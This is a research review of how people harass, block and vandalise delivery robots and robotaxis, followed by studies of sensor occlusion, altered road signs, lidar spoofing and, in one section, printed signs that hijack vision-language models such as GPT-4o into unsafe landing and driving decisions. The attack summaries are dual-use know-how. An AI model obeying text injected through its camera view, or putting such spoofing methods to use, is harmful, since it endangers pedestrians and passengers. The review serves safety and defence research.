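The researchers recorded 14 cases of interference. Six people deliberately stepped in front of a robot to see what it would do, which this report counts as a very mild form of blocking. The other eight were playing: five (three of them children) chased a robot, two pretended to kick one, and one put a drinks can on top. Nobody interfered with a robot that was already in difficulty. There was no real vandalism, compared with vandalism in one delivery in 50 at Berkeley.

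Most of the video comments about the robots' presence were positive, but 35 of them, about a fifth, expressed a wish to do something like kick a robot over or ram it with a car. In 97 comments, people worried that others would steal or abuse the robots. The 35 hostile comments are weak evidence of what anyone would do on a pavement.

The search terms selected robots that seemed lost or were behaving oddly, and people tend to help a stuck robot, so the count of 24 helpers to 14 abusers doesn't show that helping is more common or that abuse is rare. A search for "kicked" would have produced a different set. Removing staged scenes was reasonable in a study of natural behaviour, but it may also have removed pranks, which people often stage for an audience.

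Yu and colleagues suggest that people who mistreat a robot may be less likely to post the evidence, which could explain why they saw less bullying than earlier field studies had. Some abusers do post, however, and according to Wilkins, accounts linked to an influencer collective in Los Angeles shared clips of an attack on a delivery robot. At least 11 of the 13 people who freed a stuck robot were filming or knew that somebody was, and some of them might have walked on if nobody had been watching. TikTok's users are also mostly young adults, so the videos probably underrepresent children, who appear more often in field observations.

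Researchers who record on the spot what every passer-by does avoid the uploading problem and can measure what share of people did nothing. In one such study in a Utrecht park, most people ignored the prototype robots, and a smaller share moved away from them. In Aachen, children tended to explore a robot steered by a hidden operator, while some adults resisted having it on the pavement. In Tallinn, people freed delivery robots that were stuck in snow. Yu and colleagues summarise all three studies. Each covers one place and a short period, and people who vandalise robots late at night are unlikely to do so while a researcher is taking notes.

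## Surveys and experiments: why people do it

Reports and counts of tampering rarely include a reason, because the person responsible has usually left before anyone can ask. Some researchers instead show people a machine, or a film or description of one, change something about it, and record what people do or say they would do. Many of them call the behaviour "abuse" or "bullying", which is broader than tampering because it also covers insults and rude driving.

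### A car that only looked driverless

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes what people in the street did to an ordinary car that the team had disguised as driverless. The car carried fake lidar and a sign saying "Driverless Vehicle", and the driver, who stayed in control throughout, wore a costume that looked like the car seat. Interviews and videos indicated that pedestrians generally believed the car was driverless.

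Moore and colleagues saw ten cases of what they called griefing in five studies over four years in three countries. The word comes from online games, where it means harassing other players by using the game's rules in ways nobody intended. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the people were only playing. The term suits driverless cars because anyone can exploit their rule of stopping for pedestrians.

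Reactions to cars with disguised drivers varied by location. In Mexico City, some pedestrians playfully nudged their friends towards the car, according to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, while people in the Netherlands admitted they were afraid of it.

The pedestrians met the car on a real street and had not volunteered for a study, so their behaviour was more natural than answers to a questionnaire. But ten cases are too few to show what sort of person does this or why, and they don't give a rate without a count of the people who walked past and did nothing. Moore and colleagues also proposed design principles for dealing with griefing, which they called speculative and meant to start a discussion, so the principles are best read as hypotheses to test.

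They thought the behaviour might subside naturally but did not know how long that would take. Novelty probably explains some of it but can't explain all of it, because San Francisco had already had robotaxis for years when a man punched the windows of an occupied Waymo there in January 2026.

### What drivers say they would do

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea. Participants read eleven traffic scenarios and rated from one to ten how likely they were to respond aggressively to each. In one scenario, the participant is behind a slow car in the middle lane and can overtake it on the wrong side. Some participants read that a person was driving the other car, and others read that it was driving itself. Each participant saw only one version, which made it harder to guess the answer the researchers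 expected.

Participants reported a greater intention to bully the automated cars. Men reported more aggressive intentions than women, younger drivers more than older ones, and Chinese participants more than Korean ones.

The survey gives little support to the explanation that people who dislike driverless cars treat them worse. In the talk *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, Liu (2022) put the correlation between participants' attitude to automated cars and their intention to bully them at −0.087, which means the two measures share less than 1% of their variation. The shared variation was about 3% among the Chinese participants, and the Korean data showed no significant link.

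Liu suggested that drivers may see bullying a cautious machine as less risky, less upsetting and less immoral than bullying a human driver. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) tested this in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* by showing 956 people a video of one car braking hard in front of another. Participants judged the act less harshly if they thought the victim was an automated car. The difference emerged when the questions named the victim, but not when they asked about the behaviour in general. People may therefore need to be reminded that nobody is driving before they judge the act more leniently.

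This result conflicts with *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), in which participants watched 16 clips of violence and found no significant difference in how immoral the acts were when the victim was a robot or a human. A possible reason is that braking in front of a human driver endangers a person viewers can't see, so they have one less person to worry about when they hear that the car drives itself. In Bartneck and Keijsers's clips, viewers could see what happened to both the robot and human victims.

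Drivers seem to treat automated cars worse only in some situations. In another study Liu described, 622 participants reported more anger at irritating driving when they believed a machine was responsible. But when he and a colleague asked about ordinary courtesy, such as not following the car ahead too closely, the answers were much the same for automated and human-driven cars. Liu tentatively suggests that people apply a harsher standard to the machine only once something unpleasant is happening.

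*Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) found that drivers at junctions without traffic lights were less inclined to bully an automated car if the vehicles could communicate electronically. The effect was stronger among women and among older and more experienced drivers.

Most of the acts in these surveys are bad driving rather than tampering. An impatient driver who overtakes a robotaxi on the wrong side is trying to get past it, unlike the man suspected in Denver, who wants it to stay where it is.

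### Children in a shopping mall

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues tested a robot called Robovie in a shopping mall in Osaka, Japan, and described the results in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015). Children deliberately blocked the robot, especially when they were in unsupervised groups. Some went on to hit, kick or insult it. One child called it an idiot eight times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

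The team used these observations to build a statistical model that estimated the chance of abuse from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and the height of the people nearby, a simple stand-in for age. A simulation of pedestrians' movements helped the robot look ahead. When the estimated risk was high, it moved towards a busier area or taller people, where an adult might intervene. The researchers reported that children in the mall abused the robot less when it used this method, though the abuse did not stop entirely.

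The model predicted abuse without any account of what the children were thinking, which is a practical strength. Its main assumption, that adults restrain children, is reasonable in a mall on an ordinary afternoon, but the model would fail badly in a street where adults are cheering an attack. Escaping also takes time, which matters more for a robot delivering food than for one wandering around a mall.

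### Whether looking human protects a robot

Designers often give street robots faces in the hope that people will be nicer to them. The Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia have eyes with changing expressions. Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist, had already tested the idea on food delivery robots in her dissertation, completed in late 2025 at the city's Temple University.

She ran four experiments. In an interview with Temple Now (2026), the university's news site, she distinguished two motives for harming a robot. Instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money, status or attention. Moral violence is punishment, as when somebody kicks a robot for blocking the way. Participants were more willing to harm the robot for $100 than because it had malfunctioned, the opposite of what she had expected.

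Participants were about as willing to harm a robot with human features as one without them, Ouellette told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site. Telling people that robots were taking jobs made no difference either. But in the conference talk *From Fiction to Friction*, Ouellette (2025) reported that participants were more aggressive after a description that dehumanised the robot. Dehumanising descriptions may therefore increase aggression more than human features reduce it, though these were separate manipulations whose effects need not be equal and opposite.

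The $100 result needs careful interpretation because an experimenter who offers money for a kick also gives permission for it, and a participant can reasonably assume that nobody will be upset or call the police. Ouellette also counts attention as an instrumental motive, and many attacks on robots do end up on social media. Her result could plausibly extend to attention, but cash is a different kind of reward from the approval of friends.

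Ryan Calo, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, holds nearly the opposite view about appearance. In *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2025), he argues that people find it easy to attack Waymo's cars because the cars don't look like people, and that he can't imagine it happening to something more like a person. The attack on hitchBOT, which had a head and arms, counts against his view.

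In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed each of 201 participants one of three videos of people mistreating a robot. The robot was a six-legged "spider", a two-legged robot or a humanoid. Average self-reported anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Software that analysed participants' faces through their webcams detected the most anger for the two-legged robot, which participants also found the eeriest. In written answers, participants tended to discuss the spider's treatment as a technical matter and to condemn the character of those who attacked the more humanlike robots.

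The comparison has weaknesses. The three videos showed different acts, with legs broken off in one and kicks or shoves in the others, so the robot's shape was not the only difference. Participants did not rate the humanoid as significantly more human than the two-legged robot. The anger result is stronger than the guilt result. Yang and colleagues report significantly more guilt over the humanoid than over the spider, but in their detailed comparison that difference does not reach the usual threshold for significance.

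A robot's behaviour may matter more than its shape. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked participants to choose between a boring task and shaking a robot, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Most people had no problem shaking the robot when it was silent, but they chose the boring task when it made crying sounds.

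These findings are compatible. A crying robot makes the person holding it feel guilty at that moment, whereas people barely notice the eyes on a delivery robot. Wieringa's participants also had only boredom to gain by sparing the robot, while Ouellette's gave up $100. Nobody in these experiments started out angry at the robot or had friends egging them on. A whimper probably would not have the same effect on a crowd, and some people might kick the robot again to hear the noise.

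### Bystanders

Vandals often act in front of other people, so it matters whether those people step in. Connolly, Mocz and colleagues at Yale University studied this in 2020 with three small Cozmo robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, a participant and a researcher posing as a second participant built structures out of wooden blocks with the robots' help. When one robot kept making mistakes, the researcher insulted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally threw it across the table. After each incident the robot showed a sad face and shut down for ten seconds.

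For some participants, the other two robots ignored the mistreatment. For the rest, the two robots turned towards the mistreated robot and played sad animations. People intervened in both versions, for example by telling the researcher to stop, but they were more likely to do so when the other robots looked sad. But questionnaires showed no increase in empathy for the mistreated robot, or in how far participants saw its treatment as abuse.

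The Yale team offered several explanations. Participants may have felt empathy without noticing it, or begun to see the researcher as an outsider to the group. Or the robots that did nothing may have set a norm of not reacting, which held people back. A simpler possibility is that the researcher also contributed to the effect by remarking, in the sad version, that the other robots "looked sad for him", which drew attention to the mistreatment.

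Six participants saw no need to intervene because they thought the robot had no feelings or would not break. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the other person, and two worried about disrupting the task. Fear would probably stop more people from confronting a drunk stranger at midnight than a fellow volunteer at a table. Other people can also encourage mistreatment. In a pilot version, the clumsy robot destroyed something the pair had built, and one participant mildly mistreated a robot after watching the researcher do it.

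### From the questionnaire to the street

Survey answers are more useful for comparisons than for predictions. Liu's participants may well have misjudged how aggressively they drive, but if they misjudged it by the same amount for both kinds of car, the difference is still informative. A field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), which Liu cites, supports the direction of his result. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an apparently driverless car than in front of one with a visible driver, and left less space after overtaking it. But Liu also cites a 2019 study by Wong that found hardly any difference, and one by Ma and Zhang in which only drivers with an aggressive or moderate style became more aggressive towards automated cars.

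Surveys are much worse at capturing serious tampering, because so few people do it. If one driver in 50,000 would ever deliberately trap a robotaxi, a survey of 998 drivers would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. The average answer mostly reflects everyone else, so a small rise in the average need not mean that the most hostile people have become more hostile. Yet one such person can cause many incidents, as the Denver case suggests.

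Laboratory studies have a different problem, since the setting affects behaviour in two opposing ways. Participants know that researchers are watching, which should make them behave better, but they also know that the researchers chose the task, own the robot and will not punish them, which makes harm easier. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The influence of circumstances may still carry over outside the laboratory. Offering a reward, playing a cry or bringing an adult closer changed how people treated an otherwise identical machine.

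### Protest or misconduct

Criminologists debated what vandalism means long before street robots existed. *Defacing the map* (2014), a paper on vandalism of online maps, recounts Stanley Cohen's 1973 classification of vandalism by purpose. His categories included damage done for loot, for revenge, to draw attention to a cause, out of rage, and by children at play. Later writers added the wish to impress peers, and argued that people attack public property when they see it as a symbol of an unfair order.

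*Robot Vandalism* (2026) applies this tradition to the Waymos burned in Los Angeles, the Knightscope robot in San Francisco and hitchBOT. It criticises human-robot interaction researchers for treating such attacks mainly as senseless or immoral, and so looking for solutions in better design or public education. It argues that some attacks are political acts that make sense only as part of wider struggles over public space and power. *Rage against robots* (2023) makes a related comparison with the machine wreckers of past centuries.

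The three cases do not support this equally well. The Knightscope robot had become part of a local dispute, so a political reading is natural. The Los Angeles protest was certainly political, but it is disputed whether the choice of cars was too. The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* maintained that the choice was no accident. According to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*, a Waymo spokesperson replied that the company had "no reason to believe" that people had targeted its cars specifically, and that some had been dropping off passengers nearby. Waymo has an interest in giving that answer, but it could be true. hitchBOT is the weakest case, because reading that attack as a statement about technology requires attributing a view to an unknown person who has never expressed one.

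People do have grievances against self-driving cars. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that San Franciscans sent to the state's transport regulator between February 2020 and August 2023. A program matched a sentence to a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. Of the 2,283 sentences, 76 each matched dangerous encounters with the cars and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with or gesture to. Congestion, including blocked emergency vehicles, came up in 52 sentences, poor access for disabled people in 51, privacy in 42 and lost jobs in only 19.

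The counts are rough. The themes had 422 matches in total, so at least four-fifths of the sentences matched none of them. Illegal driving had no matches, even though Nordhoff quotes residents who had seen cars run a stop sign or park in a bus stop. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the comments, which are specific and often describe something the commenter saw.

Nordhoff argues that resistance, which she takes to range from voicing objections to sabotage, can be a reasonable response to legitimate concerns and deserves curiosity, not stigma. This is a useful corrective to research concerned only with how to make people accept the cars. However, the commenters in the study had chosen to write to a regulator, and the study doesn't show that any of them had ever interfered with a car. Their grievances may not be what motivates the people who do.

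Others doubt that the machines are special. Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple who supervised Ouellette, told Billy Penn that a baseline amount of vandalism happens whatever the target, and that the robots are just "the new cool thing on the block". Without them, he thinks, vandals would turn to bus stops and street signs. This explains a midnight kick in Philadelphia quite well, but nobody seems to have tested the general claim by checking whether damage to bus stops and signs falls when robots arrive. It also fits coning badly, since Safe Street Rebel targeted robotaxis specifically.

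Experts can also be too quick to read a message into attacks on robots. Penn State SSRI's *Daryl Cameron video on human empathy and robots* presents the Philadelphia attacks as a sign of concern that AI will take people's jobs. Cameron, a psychologist at Penn State, may be right that many people have that worry, but Ouellette's participants were no more willing to harm a robot after reading about job losses.

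*Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, an ethics essay in Monash Lens, argues that how people treat a robot expresses an attitude towards what the robot represents, whether or not it makes them behave worse later. The essay says this could be a reason to control one's temper with machines, and also a reason to give police and military robots "the boot". The argument explains why an attack can have a political meaning for those who see it, but not why the attacker did it.

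The disagreement matters less for engineering than for what else a company or city should do. A robot has to stay safe when somebody pushes it over, whatever the reason, and a robotaxi that blocked fewer buses would give both impatient drivers and protesters less to complain about. Crying sounds or a route past watchful adults might deter a bored teenager, but they would not address the concerns of the organisers of Safe Street Rebel, who told Gazetteer for *The robotaxis are scared* that the cars draw investment away from public transport and act as "drones on the ground". The organisers object to the cars being there at all, so better-behaved cars would not resolve their objection.

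## Tests of covered and deceived sensors

A coat thrown over a delivery robot blinds it, but the effect of a smeared lens or a false sign is much harder to predict, so researchers have tested such interference under controlled conditions. The simplest tests use only the model that labels objects in a camera image or lidar point cloud. More demanding tests run the full driving software, usually in a simulator, so that those labels feed into tracking, planning and control. A few use a physical vehicle, either a research platform or an ordinary production car.

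Tests on a model alone count wrong labels, while tests on a vehicle can count wrong moves, such as collisions or needless stops, and the results can differ widely. Most of the deception tests also relied on specialist equipment or heavy computation, which are not needed to throw an egg or move a cone.

### Dirt, rain and partial blockage

A smear has much the same effect on a camera image whether it is accidental or deliberate. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, using a standalone model that combines camera images and lidar points into a single overhead map of the scene. In recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, they blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty lens and deleted lidar points at random to imitate fog and rain. Their main measure was mean average precision, a score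 out of 100 that rises when a model finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

Dirt cut the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9. Lidar alone scored 64.7 and held up until it had lost a large share of its points, when its score fell to 34.1. The two sensors together scored 68.5, which fell only to 65.7 with dirty cameras but to 50.1 with degraded lidar.

Dirty cameras lowered the score only slightly, partly because the cameras were contributing little. Adding clean cameras to the lidar had raised the score by 3.8 points, and the dirt took away 2.8 of them. The score does not cover reading a red light or an officer's hand signal, for which cameras matter much more, so the result does not show that a robotaxi can do without them. Deleting lidar points at random is also an easier test than a real obstruction, which can remove everything in one direction.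 Kumar and colleagues say they are now studying blockage of particular regions. They did not retrain the model on dirty data, and they recommend designing and testing fusion methods with partial sensor failure in mind. Such testing is fairly new. The collection of drives they used, *nuScenes*, had no version with controlled blockage of camera, lidar and radar until *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) supplied one.

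*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a test in which researchers drove a vehicle through muddy off-road terrain in Nevada. After one day, the visibility of its front lidar was nearly zero. When the researchers reproduced that amount of mud in a controlled test, the number of points the lidar recorded on a target fell by up to 99.9%, and the strength of the returning light fell by up to 95.1%. They warned against concluding that lidars are weak on muddy roads, because they had set out to study complete blockage. A robotaxi that cleans its sensors should rarely get this dirty on city streets, so the figures are a better guide to what happens when somebody covers a sensor thoroughly. The robotaxi would then have to rely on its other sensors.

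*Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* reviews earlier experiments in which droplets on a lidar's cover reduced the number of points the lidar detected on a target, in the worst case to zero, and scratches on the cover affected how accurately it located the target. The paper explores cover materials and coatings as a remedy. NHTSA sponsored a project on how lasting degradation of cameras, radar and lidar affects driver-assistance systems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues everyday faults, such as dust that leaves fixed dark spots in an image and salt that corrodes a camera's seals. It also provides software that simulates these faults, so engineers can test how a machine behaves with an impaired sensor without waiting for the sensor to fail.

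### Altered signs and projected images

Much of the public worry about deceived cars goes back to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether someone could alter a real road sign so that software misread it from many viewpoints. Such a sign is a physical adversarial example. An altered stop sign fooled the software in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In one example, the software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

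Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers they had built, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary signs. A classifier identifies a sign already cropped from the picture, but a car has to find the sign first. The team noted that another group had failed to fool the detectors that find signs, although their own later work extended the method to one. The test did not include braking or steering. The team reasonably described the results as a contribution to building more robust vision models, but news coverage often presented them as a danger to cars already on the road.

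*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. Its altered signs consistently fooled the system in real driving. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested driver-assistance systems, which leave the human driver responsible. They showed projected and displayed images to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device. Tesla's Autopilot braked for the image of a pedestrian and stopped in the middle of a road because of a false sign. The Mobileye device issued false warnings.

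In this test, the false detection made a car on sale to the public brake. A system that brakes for pedestrians has to act on little evidence, so a brief false detection can be enough to trigger it. Nassi and colleagues proposed a check for fake objects that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks separately assess whether an object's lighting, surroundings, surface and depth look real, and the system combines their results. It had a detection rate of 99.4% with no false alarms, though a fleet of cars meets far more objects, and stranger ones, than any test set contains.

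### Signs and commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative test of altered signs. It tested whether methods that had worked on academic models would stop a commercial car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model year, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt three published methods, because none of the original teams had released code, and tested them on the roof of a parking structure.

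Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and the model used to prepare the alteration, running each three times. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. The other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, fooled the car in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. In the two successful combinations, however, the rate was well above what those papers had reported for academic models. Wang and colleagues do not know why the commercial product was easier to fool in those cases. They told the manufacturer.

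The researchers think the low overall rate has a lot to do with memory. In three of the four cars, once the software had recognised a sign, it remembered the sign and its location until the car had passed it, even if the sign had disappeared long before. An altered sign therefore has to fool such a car at every moment when recognition is possible.

Suppose a car looks at a stop sign ten times and an alteration hides the sign in 90% of looks. A test that averages over images would report 90% success. If the looks are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 50% per look, it is about one in a thousand. Real looks are not independent, because consecutive images resemble each other, so the true drop will usually be smaller. But the drop was still large when Wang and colleagues built memory into their measure and recalculated results for the three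 methods, each on the models it was designed for. Average success rates fell from 47–87% to 5–45%.

Memory also stores signs that the software detects by mistake, so a single wrong reading can be enough to mislead it. A defence against false signs therefore has to work throughout each approach, not just once, as with hidden signs.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation. Of the two cars that could read stop signs, the one that failed twice had this kind of memory, while the one that resisted every method was the only car of the four without it. Something else protected the car without it, perhaps that its software differed from the academic models the team had used to prepare the alterations.

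An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to its driver, so the test does not show whether any car would have driven through a junction. The test was also limited to cars moving at 5 mph in bright sunshine. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that these brands combine the camera's reading of signs with other sources. A robotaxi's detailed maps could in principle include the stop sign, which would make hiding it less useful, but nobody tested this.

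### False lidar returns

False laser echoes can make a lidar record objects that don't exist or miss ones that do. Until recently, nearly all research on this used one older sensor. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine lidars, old and new, with three main types of object-detection model. Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, and others give their pulses a pattern, or "fingerprint", that helps the sensor recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make deliberate interference harder.

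Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could draw a false object of any shape. This was possible on only one of the nine sensors, the old one they had all been using. Attackers could still hide real objects from newer sensors, but on the bare models, random timing reduced their success by 35% on average compared with the old sensor, and fingerprinting reduced it by 63%.

The team then ran Baidu's Apollo, a full driving system, in a simulator and had it drive towards a parked car ten times under each condition. Without interference, it never hit the car. With the fingerprinting sensor, it never hit the car under interference either, although the same interference had hidden objects from the model on its own up to 32% of the time. This was probably because the tracking software still received enough correct detections to keep track of the car.

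The sensor with random timing did much worse. Under some conditions the vehicle collided in all ten runs, about as often as with the old sensor. Random timing had seemed to reduce the problem by a third in models tested on their own, but it made almost no difference to the simulated vehicle. In one run, the software briefly detected the parked car, then lost it, and the vehicle drove into it. The software evidently didn't retain the detection as the commercial cars did with a sign, which is understandable because a parked car, unlike a sign, may drive away.

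Sato and colleagues nevertheless strongly recommend random timing, partly because it is cheap and works well against false objects. Better fingerprinting is harder because eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. Splitting each measurement into N pulses leaves each pulse with 1/N of the power and reduces the sensor's range by a factor of roughly the square root of N, so using four pulses instead of one would roughly halve the range. The choice of training data also involves a trade-off, because models that can recognise a car from a handful of points are hard to blind but more likely to detect cars that aren't there.

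The same group (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) later tested lidar spoofing on a real car and presented the results in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at a 2025 security conference. They drove the car on a test road at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Under attack, the detection model missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was within its braking distance. Some sensors with fingerprinting also lost objects in these tests, which makes the simulator result less reassuring.

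Researchers also tested the interference on a small vehicle driven by Autoware, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped well short of an inflatable car, but under interference it drove into the car. In another trial, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the interference continued.

This is the clearest case in which an attack that affected a model also affected a complete vehicle. But the collision was at walking pace, and in the faster trials no driving software was deciding whether to brake. The small vehicle also detected obstacles with a single older lidar, so it had much less to fall back on than a robotaxi does. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, and they warned robotaxi companies before publishing. They advise using newer lidars, checking that each sensor is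 still supplying usable data, and slowing down when one isn't. They think adding other types of sensor could also help, but is far from a sufficient defence at present.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) targeted the software that locates a vehicle by matching lidar scans. The attack caused position errors even in cities and indoors, where the many distinctive surfaces normally make matching reliable. The paper's defence compares the result with the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its own motion and receive no light from outside. It detected the interference accurately and reduced the error. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) starts from the finding that existing protections can still leave a car unable to detect pedestrians. It proposes recovering the scene from the complete light signal that the sensor receives, because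 the point cloud computed from that signal retains too little information after interference.

### Misleading text and robots that read

Some robots now decide what to do using a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in pictures and text and replies in text. Such a model can read any writing in view and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could exploit this in two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5, on four tasks: landing a drone in an emergency, driving a car, tracking a vehicle from the air and steering a small robot car.

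Holding up a sign did not always work. In two examples, a person's sign told the car to go on, but GPT-4o correctly chose to stop because pedestrians were crossing. The researchers used a computer search to find signs that worked more reliably. On images not used in the search, GPT-4o then made the decision the researchers wanted in 71% of landings, 91% of tracking tasks and 82% of driving scenes, compared with 0%, 0% and 2% without the signs. InternVL2.5 was wrong in the intended way in 51% to 67% of cases with the signs, but it was already wrong in 15% to 33% without them.

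In the test with the small robot car, another vehicle blocked the way, so the car should have stopped. GPT-4o's instruction was to go ahead for about 4% of photos without a sign and about 90% of photos with one. Its written reasoning included the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen the clear roof without a sign landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with one.

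The vehicle carried out the model's decision without an independent check. A separate emergency brake that reacted to any nearby obstacle would probably have stopped the robot car whatever the sign said, but the test did not include one. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out text in images or suspicious instructions in the model's output, training models to resist such signs, and adapting methods that can prove a model is safe against a limited alteration. They had not yet tested any of these. Filtering out text would be difficult because a car must still obey the text on real road signs.

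Vision-language-action models turn a picture and an instruction directly into movements. Most tests of them use robot arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on a real arm, a printed pattern in the camera's view reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In simulation, *When Alignment Fails* (2025) found that ordinary image noise made a model fail in 48% to 85% of attempts on average, depending on the kind of noise. These models may therefore struggle with a bad picture even when nobody has designed it to mislead them. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, showed that an attacker need not know the model's design, and reported that their defence reduced the damage, also in simulation.

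A robot arm missing a cup may not show how a delivery robot would behave on a pavement, and a street robot may have separate software for avoiding collisions. The results are most relevant to companies thinking of using one large model both to interpret the street and to control the wheels.

### From a wrong label to a wrong move

Few tests measure how a sensing mistake affects the vehicle's driving. *AD²* (2026), which proposes a way to detect camera interference, found few earlier attacks on complete driving systems. It studied interference with the cameras of end-to-end systems, where one neural network handles everything from sensing to control, and measured traffic violations and completed routes in a simulator with other traffic. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) explains the need for tests of the whole vehicle by citing earlier work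 in which an attack that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could have no effect on the full driving system.

A detection error must pass through several stages before it affects how the car drives. Tracking software fills short gaps, so the car can keep track of an object that is missing from a few images. Another sensor may still register the object, as in Kumar and colleagues' test, where the lidar made up for the dirty cameras. The error must also change the car's plan. A car that misses a parked van in the next lane will usually drive on as it would have anyway. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through each of these stages, states such conditions explicitly. For example, an object missing from the lidar data can lead to a collision only if the system relies on the lidar more than its other sensors and the interference continues without much interruption.

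When those conditions hold, a complete vehicle offers little extra protection. The vehicle that hit the inflatable car lost the object for so long that tracking could not fill the gap. The Tesla failed in a different way, braking after a single false detection. Needless stops are generally easier to cause than collisions because designers make cars stop when in doubt.

Results for newer driving systems are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test planners that generate possible paths and score them. Patterns limited to what somebody could physically place in the scene did less harm than direct changes to the digital image. With the physical patterns, one planner's performance score fell by no more than 3.3%, averaged over many drives. The same planner did badly when the researchers changed the image directly, so they attribute the small drop to the limits on the physical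 patterns and don't regard the planner as robust. The patterns also increased frontal collisions on some drives, which an average score can hide, but no planner left the road or drove the wrong way.

None of these studies tested a robotaxi in service. Sato and colleagues could not include Waymo's lidars in their 2023 comparison because the company doesn't sell them, and the cars in the road-sign study all had drivers. The same interference would probably affect a car with many overlapping sensors less than it affected the research vehicles. But one commercial car misread altered stop signs more often than academic models did, so a finished product is not necessarily harder to fool.

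## How the threat model differs from digital adversarial attacks

The tests of altered signs grew out of research on adversarial examples. Whether coning is a cruder version of the same attack depends on the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates mean little without a threat model, because attackers differ in their access, their knowledge of the model and how close they are to the machine. On all three points, a person with a traffic cone differs from the attacker in most of the research.

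### The digital attack as a formula

An image classifier takes a picture, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers, and returns a label such as "stop sign". In the standard digital attack, somebody looks for a small change to those numbers that makes the model as wrong as possible. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, amounts to this:

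maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture and y is its correct label. The change is δ (delta), a list with one entry for each number in the picture, so x + δ is the altered picture. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. L is the loss, which is low when the model confidently gives the right label and rises as the model moves towards a wrong one. The rest of the formula limits the attacker by capping ‖δ‖, a norm that measures the size of the whole change, at ε (epsilon).

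The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Mądry and colleagues used the norm that measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. Another norm counts how many values changed, regardless of how much, which better suits a few stickers on a sign.

To find δ, the attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows for each number in the picture whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The quickest method moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A stronger one takes many smaller steps and brings the total change back within the limit after each one.

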